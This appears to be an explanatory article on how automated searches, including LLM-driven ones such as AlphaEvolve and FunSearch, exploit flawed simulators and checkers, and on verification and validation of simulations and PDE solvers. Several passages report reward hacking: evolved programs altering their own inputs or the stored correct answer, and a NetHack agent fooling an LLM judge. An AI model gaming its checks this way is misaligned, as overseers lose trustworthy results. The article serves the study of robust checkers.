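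The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. At this scale, the ray tracer could miss panels because of its limited numerical precision, so rays passed through solid material and several panels could get credit for the same sunlight. Unlike the floating panels, this exploit depended on numerical error, so a more accurate calculation would have removed it. The team added penalties for overlap. It also strictly enforced the edges of the box, because some designs had panels outside it, where they avoided shadows.

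The simulator's output did not show that anything was wrong. After each search, a human expert and Google's coding agent Antigravity examined the best designs and decided which broke physical laws, and the agent then wrote the patches. With the patches in place, the search found the designs below. The area column gives the limit on total panel area as a multiple of the flat panel's area.

| Design | Area | Energy in a day (flat panel = 1) |
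|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tilted Sawtooth: a corrugated roof with east and west walls | 3 | 1.82 |
| High Table: a flat roof on east and west walls | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, from 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Cavity open to the south, with a central divider | 5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle: a dense grid of walls and sloping partitions | up to 20 | 2.29 |

The paper gives 1,012 milliwatt-hours for the flat panel and 2,331 for the cavity. These amounts fit a model a few centimetres wide, not a 20-metre structure, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute figures.

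The new designs have been scored only in the patched simulator, for one summer day and without electrical losses. It is believable that they double the energy of a flat panel, because the 2012 experiments found gains at least as large for other three-dimensional shapes. The cavity's lead over the open cube is only 2.9%. That may be a real improvement, but a search for the highest score also favors designs that the simulator overrates, so a remaining error of that size could produce the same lead.

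### A function that passes at every test point

The exploit with the slivers closely resembles one in mathematics, where a checker tests whether a function is positive between 0 and 1 by evaluating it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this kind of checker a "leaky verifier". A finer grid does not help, because on a grid with n intervals the function cos(2πnx) equals 1 at every grid point and −1 halfway between them. Random test points would expose these functions, which are negative on half the interval. But a function that is negative only on a stretch one ten-thousandth wide would pass a test at 1,000 random points about nine times in ten.

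A limit on how steep the function can be closes the gap. Suppose the slope never exceeds L in either direction and the grid points are a distance h apart. Every x is then within h/2 of some grid point a, so

f(x) ≥ f(a) − Lh/2

If the value at every grid point is greater than Lh/2, the function is positive everywhere. With ten intervals, the function above is cos(20πx), whose slope reaches 20π, or about 62.8. Since h is 0.1, its grid values would have to be greater than 3.14 to pass. They are only 1, so the checker rejects the function.

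The new checker is sound, but it also rejects some correct candidates. The function (x − 0.35)² + 0.01 is positive everywhere, and its slope is at most 1.3 in this range. With h = 0.1 the threshold is 0.065, and the function fails because its value at 0.3 is only 0.0125. With h = 0.01 the threshold drops to 0.0065, and the function passes, but this takes more computing because the checker must test 101 points instead of 11. The checker also needs a reliable value of L. It can calculate one from the coefficients of a polynomial, but not for a program when only the outputs are available.

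The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the study's authors, describes a similar case in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). The team wanted a polygon in which each corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Their first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve then put many corners in almost the same place, where the differences between distances were too small for the checker to detect. Tao suggests using exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic (which calculates with ranges certain to contain the true value) and scoring any remaining uncertainty as the worst case.

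The team took this approach with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can go round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposes a path as a list of positions, and a checker that tested only those positions would miss a sofa that cut through a wall between them. The team's checker counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the motion. AlphaEvolve still came within 0.02% of the best possible area for the classic problem. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a proven volume of at least 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs. The proven volume is about 0.03 below the estimate but still higher than both earlier estimates. A sound checker is therefore possible for at least some problems with continuous motion.

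### Exploits before and after language models

Searches exploited simulators long before language models could write programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, designs or simulated creatures by random changes and selection. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved creatures to swim in a simulator that used Euler's method, the simple solver from the pendulum example. Some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

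The extra energy can come from the solver's Euler steps. In a small swing with a natural frequency of Ω radians per second, each step of length Δt multiplies the energy by 1 + (Ω Δt)². With steps of 0.01 seconds, a pendulum one metre long gains about 10% in the first second. Over the same second, the energy of a part that swings ten times as fast grows by a factor of more than 10,000. The solver can therefore be accurate for ordinary movements and very inaccurate for the fast ones that the search comes to favour.

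Other searches found different weak points. One simulator of soft robots saved computing by taking longer time steps for smaller bodies. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them out and moved them along the ground. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, some solutions applied a braking force too large for the computer to store. The value overflowed to zero, and the checker scored this as a perfectly gentle landing.

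Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, added 26 more anecdotes and concluded that foundation models (large models trained on broad data, including LLMs) "supercharge" the old problems. One change is that candidates are now often programs, which may be able to access the checker itself. FunSearch's developers saw programs that changed their own inputs or returned complex numbers where the checker expected ordinary ones. In one case the evolved code found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the target easier to reach.

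Language models can also make a search strong enough to find rare flaws in a checker that held up under weaker searches. In the video game NetHack, researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to train an agent to find a character called the Oracle. The agent achieved a 40% success rate without finding the real Oracle. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the checker counted the task as complete. Earlier methods had not found this exploit in the same environment, and the researchers suspected that the new agent explored more deeply.

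Replacing a simulator with real equipment doesn't prevent exploits either. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which a search adjusted a real circuit to produce a steady oscillation. The winning circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough to pass a two-millisecond test. Researchers chose all of these anecdotes because they were surprising, so they show that exploits occur in many kinds of search, but not how often.

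### When repair is enough

When a search exploits a bug, researchers can fix it and run the search again, but the next search may exploit another. Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in this process, since it can be an efficient way to debug a simulator. After Sims fixed his simulator, the creatures evolved many realistic ways of moving. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, the hiders won by running away forever until the researchers added walls. Later, hiders pushed ramps out through the walls, and seekers rode on top of boxes.

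The winner will be genuine once the checker has been repaired enough that the best genuine candidate scores higher than every exploit the search can reach, even if some flaws remain. This is easier when a fix removes a whole class of flaws. The test for connected panels excludes every detached piece, and the limit on slope excludes every dip between grid points. But a rule against panels narrower than one millimetre might only move the search to slightly wider panels. It can also help to limit the search to candidates that the checker handles well. The soft-robot simulator's designers did this in part when they set a minimum body size.

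*Effective Harness Engineering* presents Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent looks for remaining exploits by reading each program that passes the checker. Vesper bars any exploit the agent identifies from becoming a parent. This is a sensible defence against programs that tamper with their own scoring, but reading the code may not reveal that a design takes advantage of a small numerical error. People can also overlook such an error if the design looks sensible and the gain is small, say 3%. To trust that gain, researchers need to know that the simulator's error is well below 3% for the unusual designs that the search tends to select, and tests on ordinary designs cannot establish that.

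## What counts as ground truth for a simulation

A simulator may overrate a solar panel by 3% because its code contains a mistake, its grid or time steps are too coarse, or its equations leave out something that affects the real panel. The fourth premise, that simulations offer no clear ground truth, combines three questions that have different answers: whether the code is free of mistakes, whether the solution is close to the exact one, and whether the equations describe the real system.

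### Verification and validation

Verification checks the code and the solution, while validation checks the simulation against the real system. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching guide from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), splits verification into *code verification*, which establishes that a program correctly implements its mathematical model, and *solution verification*, which establishes how accurate one output is for the problem at hand.

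For code verification, developers need a test problem with a known solution. They run the program on finer and finer grids and check that the error shrinks at the expected rate. Solution verification estimates the error on a new problem whose exact answer is unknown. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, warns that users often skip solution verification because they think a good program guarantees a good answer. He describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations", phrases he borrows from earlier writers.

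Roache does not count reading the source code as verification, because no amount of reading shows that a program is correct. Very few mistakes would survive a proper test on a series of grids. He also wants developers to finish verifying a program before comparing it with any experiment. Otherwise a coding mistake and a wrong equation might cancel out, and the program would match the data by luck.

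### A heated rod, a wing and the climate

Take a copper rod one metre long with its ends in ice water at 0°C. At the start, the temperature at a distance of x metres along the rod is 100 sin(πx) degrees, so the middle is at 100°C. The heat equation from the first section then has the exact solution

u(x, t) = 100 e^(−απ²t) sin(πx)

For copper, απ²t reaches 1 after about 15 minutes, when the middle of the rod should be at 100/e, or 36.79°C. A standard solver that divides the rod into 10 pieces and takes very short time steps gives 37.09°C. With 20 pieces it gives 36.86°C, so the error falls to about a quarter, as it should for this method. If a typing mistake made α 1% too small, the error would level off at about 0.37°C, however fine the grid was.

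Both verification questions therefore have definite answers for the rod. But the equation assumes that heat leaves only through the ends, and a bare rod also loses heat through its sides. If the rod is two centimetres thick and surrounded by still air at 0°C, its middle will be at roughly 22°C after the same 15 minutes. The finer simulation is therefore about 15 degrees away from the real rod's temperature, even though it is within 0.1 degrees of the exact solution.

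No formula gives the solution for air flowing over a wing. Roy explains in *Verification* that exact solutions of complicated equations usually depend on simplified shapes or physics. Engineers can still verify the code on simplified problems and estimate the error for the real wing from solutions on several grids. Roy cautions that these estimates are reliable only if the grids are fine enough for the error to shrink at its theoretical rate, which is extremely difficult to achieve in complex applications.

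Validating the wing simulation means comparing it with wind tunnel measurements. Roache gives the example of a program that treats air as incompressible. It can disagree with experiments on *dynamic stall*, the sudden loss of lift on a rapidly tilting wing, because compression affects dynamic stall even at surprisingly low speeds. He attributes this failure to the choice of equations, since the program solves its equations correctly. The measurements have errors too. Roache notes that data from one wind tunnel may disagree with data from another, or even with an earlier run in the same tunnel.

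A simulation of a newly invented wing is even harder to check. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, on a NASA website, defines *prediction* as using a model under conditions for which nobody has validated it. According to the glossary, verification and validation cannot formally estimate a prediction's accuracy, and the best anyone can do is point to the most similar validated case. Simulating an unusual design from a language model is usually a prediction in this sense.

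A climate projection calculates how the climate would change if emissions followed an assumed path. Modellers can verify parts of the code on simple flows, but the numerical error of the whole model is harder to define. Approximate formulas stand in for clouds and other processes smaller than the grid, and modellers often adjust these formulas when they refine the grid. The finer model then solves slightly different equations, so its results need not approach the exact solution of the original equations. Modellers can validate the model against past measurements, but they have no measurements yet for a projection of the 2080s. If emissions take another path, they will never be able to test that projection directly. Curry (2011), in *Verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, describes a debate between scientists and engineers over how verification and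 validation should work for climate models.

### Programs whose correct output nobody knows

Software testers face a version of this problem with ordinary programs. They usually assume they have an *oracle*, a way to tell whether an output is correct. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued that this assumption is often unrealistic, because people write many programs to find answers they don't already know. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if checking its output would take an extraordinary amount of time.

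According to Weyuker, testers can still compare the program with a second one written independently by someone else, run it on simple inputs with known answers, or reject outputs that cannot be right. Simulation scientists use much the same methods. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* goes further and treats oracles in general as useful but fallible, because they can miss an error or raise a false alarm.

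A checker also doesn't always need the correct output in advance. FunSearch's checker could confirm a record cap set although nobody knows the size of the largest one. Similarly, a computer can put a proposed solution back into an equation and calculate the *residual*, the amount by which the solution fails to satisfy the equation. For the heated rod, a small residual guarantees a small error if the starting temperatures and the temperatures at the rod's ends are right, because conduction damps disturbances. A chaotic system amplifies disturbances, so a solution can have a tiny residual and still end up far from the exact trajectory.

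### Whether anyone can verify a model of nature

In the early 1990s, US agencies were using computer models to assess whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could store nuclear waste, and official documents described models as "validated". *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system.

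They wrote that verifying a statement means demonstrating its truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where the meanings of the symbols determine whether the statement is true. A groundwater model is open. It requires values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but geologists can measure this only in some places, and usually at a much smaller scale than the model's grid. The measurements also depend on further assumptions.

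If such a model's prediction fails, it may be impossible to tell which assumption was wrong. If the prediction succeeds, a different model might have given the same result, or two errors might have cancelled. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true is a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*. Oreskes and her co-authors concluded that agreement with data can only *confirm* a model, which means making it more probable, and that confirmation is always partial. They also cited a review of five follow-up studies of groundwater models, in which none of the models had accurately predicted the future.

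Roache replied that the three had "no intuitive concept of error tolerance, or of range of applicability". In his view, an engineer needs to know only whether a model's error is small enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines validation this way, as checking whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, where the intended use determines the tolerance. Oberkampf and Trucano's *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (2007) reports that these methods have fundamentally improved the credibility of simulations in several fields, including underground nuclear waste storage, one of the fields Oreskes and her co-authors criticised. However, nobody can yet check a forecast of how a store will perform over thousands of years.

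This dispute is partly about words. Oreskes and colleagues grant that the closed mathematical components of a model may be verifiable, and they consider comparison with exact solutions a critical step, though they prefer to call it benchmarking. Roache's "verification" covers only this mathematical part. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, likewise argue that scientists can carry out verification with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck.

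The remaining disagreement is about extrapolation. A stated tolerance is a good answer to Oreskes and her co-authors within the range that experiments cover, but their objection still holds outside it. The NPARC glossary says much the same about predictions.

However, their argument applies to computing as well as physics. By the same logic, no general claim about the natural world is ever certain. Google's data-centre simulator, which helped AlphaEvolve find a useful scheduling rule, models discrete jobs and machines, but it is also open in this sense because future jobs may differ from past ones.

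### How long two correct solvers agree

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a very simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Its trajectories typically never settle down or repeat, but they stay in a bounded region shaped like a butterfly's wings. The system is *chaotic*: the gap between two nearby trajectories grows on average like e^(0.906t) until it is about as large as the region allows. The number 0.906 is the system's *Lyapunov exponent*. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches order one when

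10⁻¹⁶ × e^(0.906t) = 1,  so t = ln(10¹⁶) / 0.906 = 36.8 / 0.906 ≈ 41

*On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation* (Liao and Wang, 2013) reports several results that test this formula. The first two rows below come from a comparison of 29 standard solvers.

| Initial error | Time to reach order one, by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (single precision) | 18 | Solvers agree until about 16.9 |
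| 10⁻¹⁶ (double precision) | 41 | Solvers agree until about 35.4 |
| 10⁻²⁰ (a change in the starting value of z) | 51 | Trajectories separate after 51 |
| 10⁻⁴¹⁸⁰ (4,180-digit arithmetic) | About 10,600 | Reliable to at least 10,000 |

Solvers depart from the true trajectory somewhat earlier than the formula predicts because they make a new rounding error at every step. In experiments using arithmetic with K digits, the computed trajectory stays reliable for about 2.50K − 4.26 units of time, or about 36 units for 16 digits. Each extra digit therefore adds only about 2.5 units. Wang and Li (2014), in *On the relation between reliable computation time, float-point precision*, derive nearly the same rule from how rounding errors grow.

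Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, shows what this means in practice. He solved the Lorenz equations twice from the same starting point with the same program, and changed only the error tolerance, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. At t = 50, the two runs gave these values:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 10⁻⁸ | 2.04 | 3.74 | 9.95 |
| Tolerance 10⁻⁹ | −3.41 | −5.38 | 17.82 |

The program worked properly both times. A checker that compared a candidate solver with an ordinary reference solution at t = 50 would almost certainly reject the candidate even if it was correct, so such a comparison is useful only at early times.

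Choosing a better solver doesn't remove the problem. *Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations* (2017) describes a comparison of seven solvers on another chaotic system. All seven conserved energy almost perfectly, but they lost the true trajectory at the same rate, which was determined by the system's Lyapunov exponent.

The exact trajectory still exists as ground truth, because the equations and the starting point determine it. For the Lorenz system, Liao and Wang calculated it up to t = 10,000 with 1,200 processors in about nine days, and confirmed it with a more precise run. A classical fourth-order solver would need about 3 × 10¹⁶⁰ years to reach even t = 1,000.

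The calculated trajectory may have little to do with any real fluid, though. Liao and Wang estimate that random molecular motion makes the temperature of a cube of air 10 kilometres wide fluctuate by about one part in 10¹⁹. A change of 10⁻²⁰ is enough to alter the trajectory completely after t = 51, so no real fluid has a starting state precise enough to determine the trajectory they calculated.

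### What shadowing rescues

When Corless plotted his two runs, they traced what looked like the same butterfly. He explains this by treating each run as an exact solution of slightly disturbed Lorenz equations. The disturbance is the residual, which never exceeded about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ in the first run and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the second. A model of a real system always leaves out some small effects, and if these are larger than the residual, the numerical solution is as accurate as the model justifies. Some long-run statistics, such as the share of time the state spends in each region, hardly change under disturbances of this size.

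This defence is weaker if scientists know the equations very precisely and are unsure only of the starting point, as with the motion of planets. They can then look for a *shadow*, an exact trajectory of the original equations that starts at a slightly different point and stays close to the computed one. *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016) restates a well-known example, which uses the chaotic rule

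xₙ₊₁ = 3.8 xₙ (1 − xₙ)

A computed sequence that starts at 0.4 stays within 10⁻⁸ of an exact sequence with a slightly different starting point for 10 million steps. After about 100 steps, however, it bears no resemblance to the exact sequence that starts at 0.4.

A shadow can exist because a chaotic system amplifies errors in some directions and shrinks them in others, and a small change to the starting point can offset the amplified errors. In a *uniformly hyperbolic* system, which separates the growing and shrinking directions cleanly everywhere, every sufficiently accurate computed trajectory has a shadow for all time. Koçak, Palmer and Coomes, in *Shadowing in Ordinary Differential Equations*, say that chaotic systems are seldom uniformly hyperbolic, but they give a theorem that can establish shadows for long finite times. The shadow may run slightly ahead of or behind the computed trajectory,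 because errors along the direction of motion neither grow nor shrink exponentially.

Shadowing does not make a forecast from a given starting point accurate, because the shadowing trajectory starts from a different point. According to *On Various Types of Shadowing for Geometric Lorenz Flows* (2013), a simplified mathematical version of the Lorenz system has the ordinary shadowing property only in very restricted cases, although it does have a weaker one. *Efficient method for detection of periodic orbits in chaotic maps and flows* (2007) notes that some other chaotic systems have no long shadowing trajectories.

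Even an exact trajectory can be unrepresentative. A pendulum balanced perfectly upside down satisfies its equations, but real pendulums don't stay there. Many chaotic systems also have infinitely many unstable trajectories that repeat forever. *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (2020) examines whether a shadow could be one of these exceptional trajectories, whose averages could differ from those of almost every real run.

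The evidence that simulations get long-run statistics right is stronger than the theory explaining why. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) explains that if a system has the shadowing property, averages along a computed trajectory are close to averages along some exact one. Numerical studies suggest that simulations of many other systems also give reliable statistics. In *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale’s 14th Problem*, Tucker (2002) proved that the Lorenz equations have a *strange attractor*, an intricate set that draws in nearby trajectories, so the butterfly is not a product of rounding. But Corless considers it an open problem why long computed trajectories usually give the right statistics. Liao and Wang are more pessimistic, citing work on chaotic systems for which there is no fundamental reason to expect computed statistics to be even approximately correct.

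### Five claims and the truth each needs

Whether a simulation has a ground truth therefore depends on the claim a checker has to test. The first two claims in the table are about mathematics, and so is the third if it concerns the equations rather than the real system. Some questions about long-run behaviour are *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer them in every case.

| Claim | Truth it needs | How far people can obtain it |
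|---|---|---|
| The program solves the stated equation | Exact solutions of test problems that use the same equation | Usually, with simplified or artificial problems |
| The trajectory is accurate | The exact trajectory from the given starting point | Closely for systems that damp errors; for a limited time in chaotic ones, longer with more digits |
| The long-run statistics are right | Averages over typical exact trajectories | Usually by comparing long runs; by proof for few systems |
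| The proposed law is true | The behaviour of the real system wherever the law is meant to hold | Only in part, through measurements at some places and times |
| The device works | The performance of the device itself in use | By building and measuring it, within the accuracy of the instruments and the conditions of the test |

The last claim can be true even if the others are false. If careful measurements show that a new wing has less drag, it has less drag under those conditions, even if the simulation that led to the design was wrong.

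## Numerical checks against known equations

When the equations are known, a checker only has to test whether a candidate solves them. The candidate may be a single solution but is more often a solver. Most of these equations are *partial differential equations* (PDEs), which, like the heat equation, involve rates of change in space as well as time. Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, divide the work of language models on PDEs into finding the equations, solving them, and using the solutions to choose a design or a control. To check a candidate, researchers can compare it with a reference solution, substitute its output into the equation, run it on finer grids, or test it on a problem constructed to have a known answer.

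### Comparison with a reference solution

Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025), in *CodePDE*, turned the solving of PDEs into a programming task for language models. The prompt states the equation, and the model writes a Python function that takes the starting values and a list of times and returns the solution at those times. The checker runs the function on 100 cases for each equation. If u is the reference solution and û is the program's output, the score is the average over the cases of

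‖u − û‖ / ‖u‖

where ‖·‖ measures overall size as the root of the summed squares. A score of 0.01 means that the error is typically 1% of the solution.

The team tried 16 language models on five equations. On the first attempt, 41% of the programs ran without a bug, and 84% did after up to four rounds of debugging. The models then received the most accurate programs with their scores and tried to improve them. The best resulting programs were more accurate than the team's hand-written solvers on four of the five equations. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen as they travel, the error fell to 0.000106, compared with 0.000355 for the hand-written solver. On the remaining equation, which describes a substance that spreads and reacts, the best program had more than seven times the hand-written solver's error. The hand-written solver used an exact formula for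 the reaction, while the models' programs approximated it in steps.

Li and colleagues also ran FunSearch on the same equations, with a debugging step added, and it performed about as well as their own procedure. The FunSearch loop, which found the cap set, therefore also works on continuous systems when someone supplies reference solutions.

The weak point in these checks is the reference data. One of the five equations, advection, describes a shape moving at constant speed, so its exact solution is the starting shape shifted by the distance travelled. The hand-written solver used this exact solution and scored 0.00103, but one of the refined programs got a better score, 0.00082. No program can be more accurate than the exact solution, so the reference data, or the step that places the exact solution on the grid, probably contains an error of about 0.001. Below that level, a better score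 may mean only that a program makes errors similar to those in the reference.

### The residual and what it bounds

The residual needs no reference. Suppose the equation is dx/dt = f(x) and the candidate's output û satisfies

dû/dt = f(û) + r(t)

Then r(t) is the residual, and a computer can calculate it from û alone. How much error it permits depends on how strongly the equation amplifies small differences. Let L be a *Lipschitz constant* of f, meaning that f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and y. If û starts at the right value and the residual never exceeds r in size, the gap between û and the exact solution grows at a rate of at most L times the gap, plus r. At time T the error is therefore at most

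r (exp(LT) − 1) / L

With L = 1 and r = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.022 at T = 10 and about 485 at T = 20. Errors this large can occur. For example, dx/dt = x has L = 1, and its solution starting at 0 stays at 0, but a candidate that starts there with a constant residual of 10⁻⁶ reaches about 485 at T = 20.

The bound can also be far larger than the true error. The equation dx/dt = −x has the same L, but it damps errors, so the same residual never causes an error above 10⁻⁶. For the heated copper rod, cut into 100 pieces, the bound after 15 minutes contains a factor with more than 1,700 digits, although conduction keeps the true error small.

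Some wrong answers have no residual at all. A temperature of zero everywhere satisfies the heat equation perfectly, so the checker must also test the starting values and the conditions at the boundary. Sampling is another danger. Without viscosity, Burgers' equation is

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0

Let u be 1 to the left of a moving jump and 0 to the right. Since u is constant on each side, both terms vanish everywhere except at the jump, whatever the jump's speed. Only a speed of 1/2 is physically right, because the total amount of u must grow at the rate u flows in from the left. A checker that calculates the residual only at points away from the jump would accept any speed.

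For these reasons, researchers often use the residual to guide a search and a different measure to judge the results. In *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve their own solvers, the agents rank possible equations by residual, then use the error against reference solutions to choose among them and repair the solver. *RSI-PDEbench* also notes that accurate solutions do not prove an agent has found the right coefficients, since different coefficients can produce nearly the same solution.

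### Evolving neural solvers

*EvoPINN* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) takes a place and a time and returns the solution's value there. Training adjusts the network until the residual and the errors at the start and the boundary are small at a set of sampled points. How well this works depends heavily on the network's design and the training program. EvoPINN has a language model rewrite one of these at a time.

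Each network trains on the residual, but the search ranks the designs by their error against a reference solution. A candidate may change how its training loss weights the residual, so the losses of two candidates are not comparable. The checker also rejects programs that differ from their parent only in names or numerical constants, and limits every candidate to the same training budget.

Each search ran for seven generations of eight proposals, so it tested at most 56 designs per equation. Yin and colleagues then fixed the winning design, retrained it from scratch five times, and measured its error on points not used in the selection. They did the same for the best of 16 expert designs for each equation. The table shows average relative errors, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

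| Equation | Starting design | Best expert design | EvoPINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.70 | 0.0047 ± 0.0008 | 0.0041 ± 0.0010 |
| Burgers | 0.00031 | 0.00025 ± 0.00012 | 0.00017 ± 0.00005 |
| Wave | 0.35 | 0.0160 ± 0.0024 | 0.0139 ± 0.0030 |
| Heat, two dimensions | 0.0045 | 0.00110 ± 0.00019 | 0.00111 ± 0.00039 |

The search improved greatly on the starting design for the Poisson and wave equations. It also outperformed the expert design on three equations, but this lead is less certain because each margin was smaller than the spread between runs of the expert design. The expert design did very slightly better on the heat equation.

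The team measured the effect of the checker's feedback on two equations, and it mattered a lot on one of them, the wave equation. When the language model wrote 56 independent designs without feedback, the best had an error of 0.23 on that equation, about 17 times EvoPINN's. On Burgers' equation, the same procedure reached an error of 0.00021, close to EvoPINN's.

### Refining the grid

Halving the grid spacing for the heated rod cut the solver's error to about a quarter. In general, if h is the spacing between grid points, the error of most methods is roughly

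E(h) ≈ C hᵖ

once h is small enough, where C depends on the problem and p is the method's *order of accuracy*. Halving the spacing divides the error by 2ᵖ, so two runs are enough to measure p:

| Grid spacing | Error | Previous error divided by this one | Order p |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.004 | – | – |
| h/2 | 0.001 | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 |
| h/4 | 0.00025 | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 |

If theory predicts order 2 for the method, these figures are evidence that the program implements it correctly. A measured order of 1 would point to a mistake, often in how the program handles the boundary.

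The test also works, in a weaker form, when nobody knows the exact solution. Suppose all three results in the table lie on the same side of the true value. The first two runs then differ by 0.003 and the last two by 0.00075, and the ratio is again 4. Dividing the last difference by 2² − 1 = 3 gives 0.00025, which is the error of the finest run. Engineers can estimate the error for a real wing this way.

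This weaker form shows that a program is converging, but not whether it is converging to the correct solution. The rod program with α 1% too small would pass, because its results still approach one another at the normal rate. A program that returned zero on every grid would show no differences between grids.

Li and colleagues applied a test of this kind to the solvers in *CodePDE*. For compressible flow, the hardest of their five equations, 60.5% of the solvers failed on average. GPT-4o mini, a small model, had a failure rate of only 8.6% because it usually wrote simple first-order methods. Stronger models more often tried higher-order methods, which are more accurate when they work. A high pass rate can therefore result from choosing simpler methods.

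### Manufactured solutions

To learn whether a solver converges to the right answer, developers can choose the answer first. They pick a smooth function, put it into the equation, and calculate the extra term that would make it an exact solution. This is the *method of manufactured solutions*. Take Burgers' equation with viscosity ν and a forcing term s:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x² + s

Choose a wave that travels at speed c,

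u(x, t) = a + b sin θ, with θ = 2π(x − ct)

Its derivatives are

∂u/∂t = −2πbc cos θ
∂u/∂x = 2πb cos θ
∂²u/∂x² = −4π²b sin θ

so the forcing has to be

s = 2πb (a + b sin θ − c) cos θ + 4π²νb sin θ

The developer gives the solver this forcing and the starting wave, then compares the solver's output with the chosen function at every grid point. The forcing doesn't have to be one that a real fluid could experience, because the test is purely mathematical. The test works even for nonlinear equations that nobody can solve by hand, because differentiating a known function is easy.

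Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, used this wave to check a collection of solvers. Two first-order methods had measured orders of 0.99 and 1.00, and three second-order methods had orders between 1.97 and 1.99. For Darcy flow, the slow seepage of a fluid through porous material, the error fell about fourfold each time the number of cells per side doubled, from 0.00112 at 16 cells to 0.0000175 at 128, which is order 2.00. They point out that manufactured solutions reveal sign errors that comparing grids would miss. If a program had the wrong sign in front of u ∂u/∂x, for example, refining the grid would bring its results closer together but not closer to the chosen wave.

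A badly chosen function can hide mistakes. If u is a straight line in x, then ∂²u/∂x² is zero, and the test cannot detect a wrong viscosity. A smooth wave does little to test how the program handles a sudden jump. A language model that can read the formula for the chosen solution can write a program that just prints it, so the checker should supply only the starting values and the forcing. Even a perfect result is only code verification, which checks whether the program solves the equations correctly and not whether the equations describe the physical system.

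### A graded reward for training

After this audit, Cai and colleagues used a PDE checker to train language models, which is the use of checkers that Wei's law concerns. Their models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each first learned from examples of working solvers, which covered eight families of equations and 71 standard methods. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the checker gave each program the reward

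R = V × exp(−E / 0.05) × exp(−D / 2)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. E is the relative error against a hidden reference solution. D compares residuals. If ρ(û) is the size of the program's residual and ρ(u) that of the reference, then

D = |ρ(û) − ρ(u)| / ρ(u)

The reference has a residual because it is a numerical solution too, and the formula gives no extra reward for a smaller one.

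An error of 10% multiplies the reward by 0.14, an error of 1% by 0.82, and an error of 0.1% by 0.98. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% raises the reward greatly, but reducing it below 0.1% adds almost nothing.

In the evaluation, a program succeeded on a case if its error was at most 1%. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model never succeeded. Afterwards it succeeded 68% of the time with one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded in 83% of cases. The largest of the three models reached 89% and 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, reached 24% and 50% without special training or debugging.

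To find out what the accuracy factor contributed, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model again with V as the only reward, and once more with V and the accuracy factor but no residual factor:

| | V only | V and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one attempt | 58% | 71% |
| Success with at least one of eight attempts | 76% | 84% |
| Median error of the best of eight | 0.0010 | 0.00062 |

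The graded reward cut the error by 38%, but the pass-or-fail reward it was compared with accepted any program that ran and produced finite numbers, however inaccurate. The experiment shows that rewarding accuracy helps, but not that a graded score is better than a simple test for an error below 1%. There is no sign that the residual factor helped, since the model trained with the full reward did about as well as the one trained without that factor.

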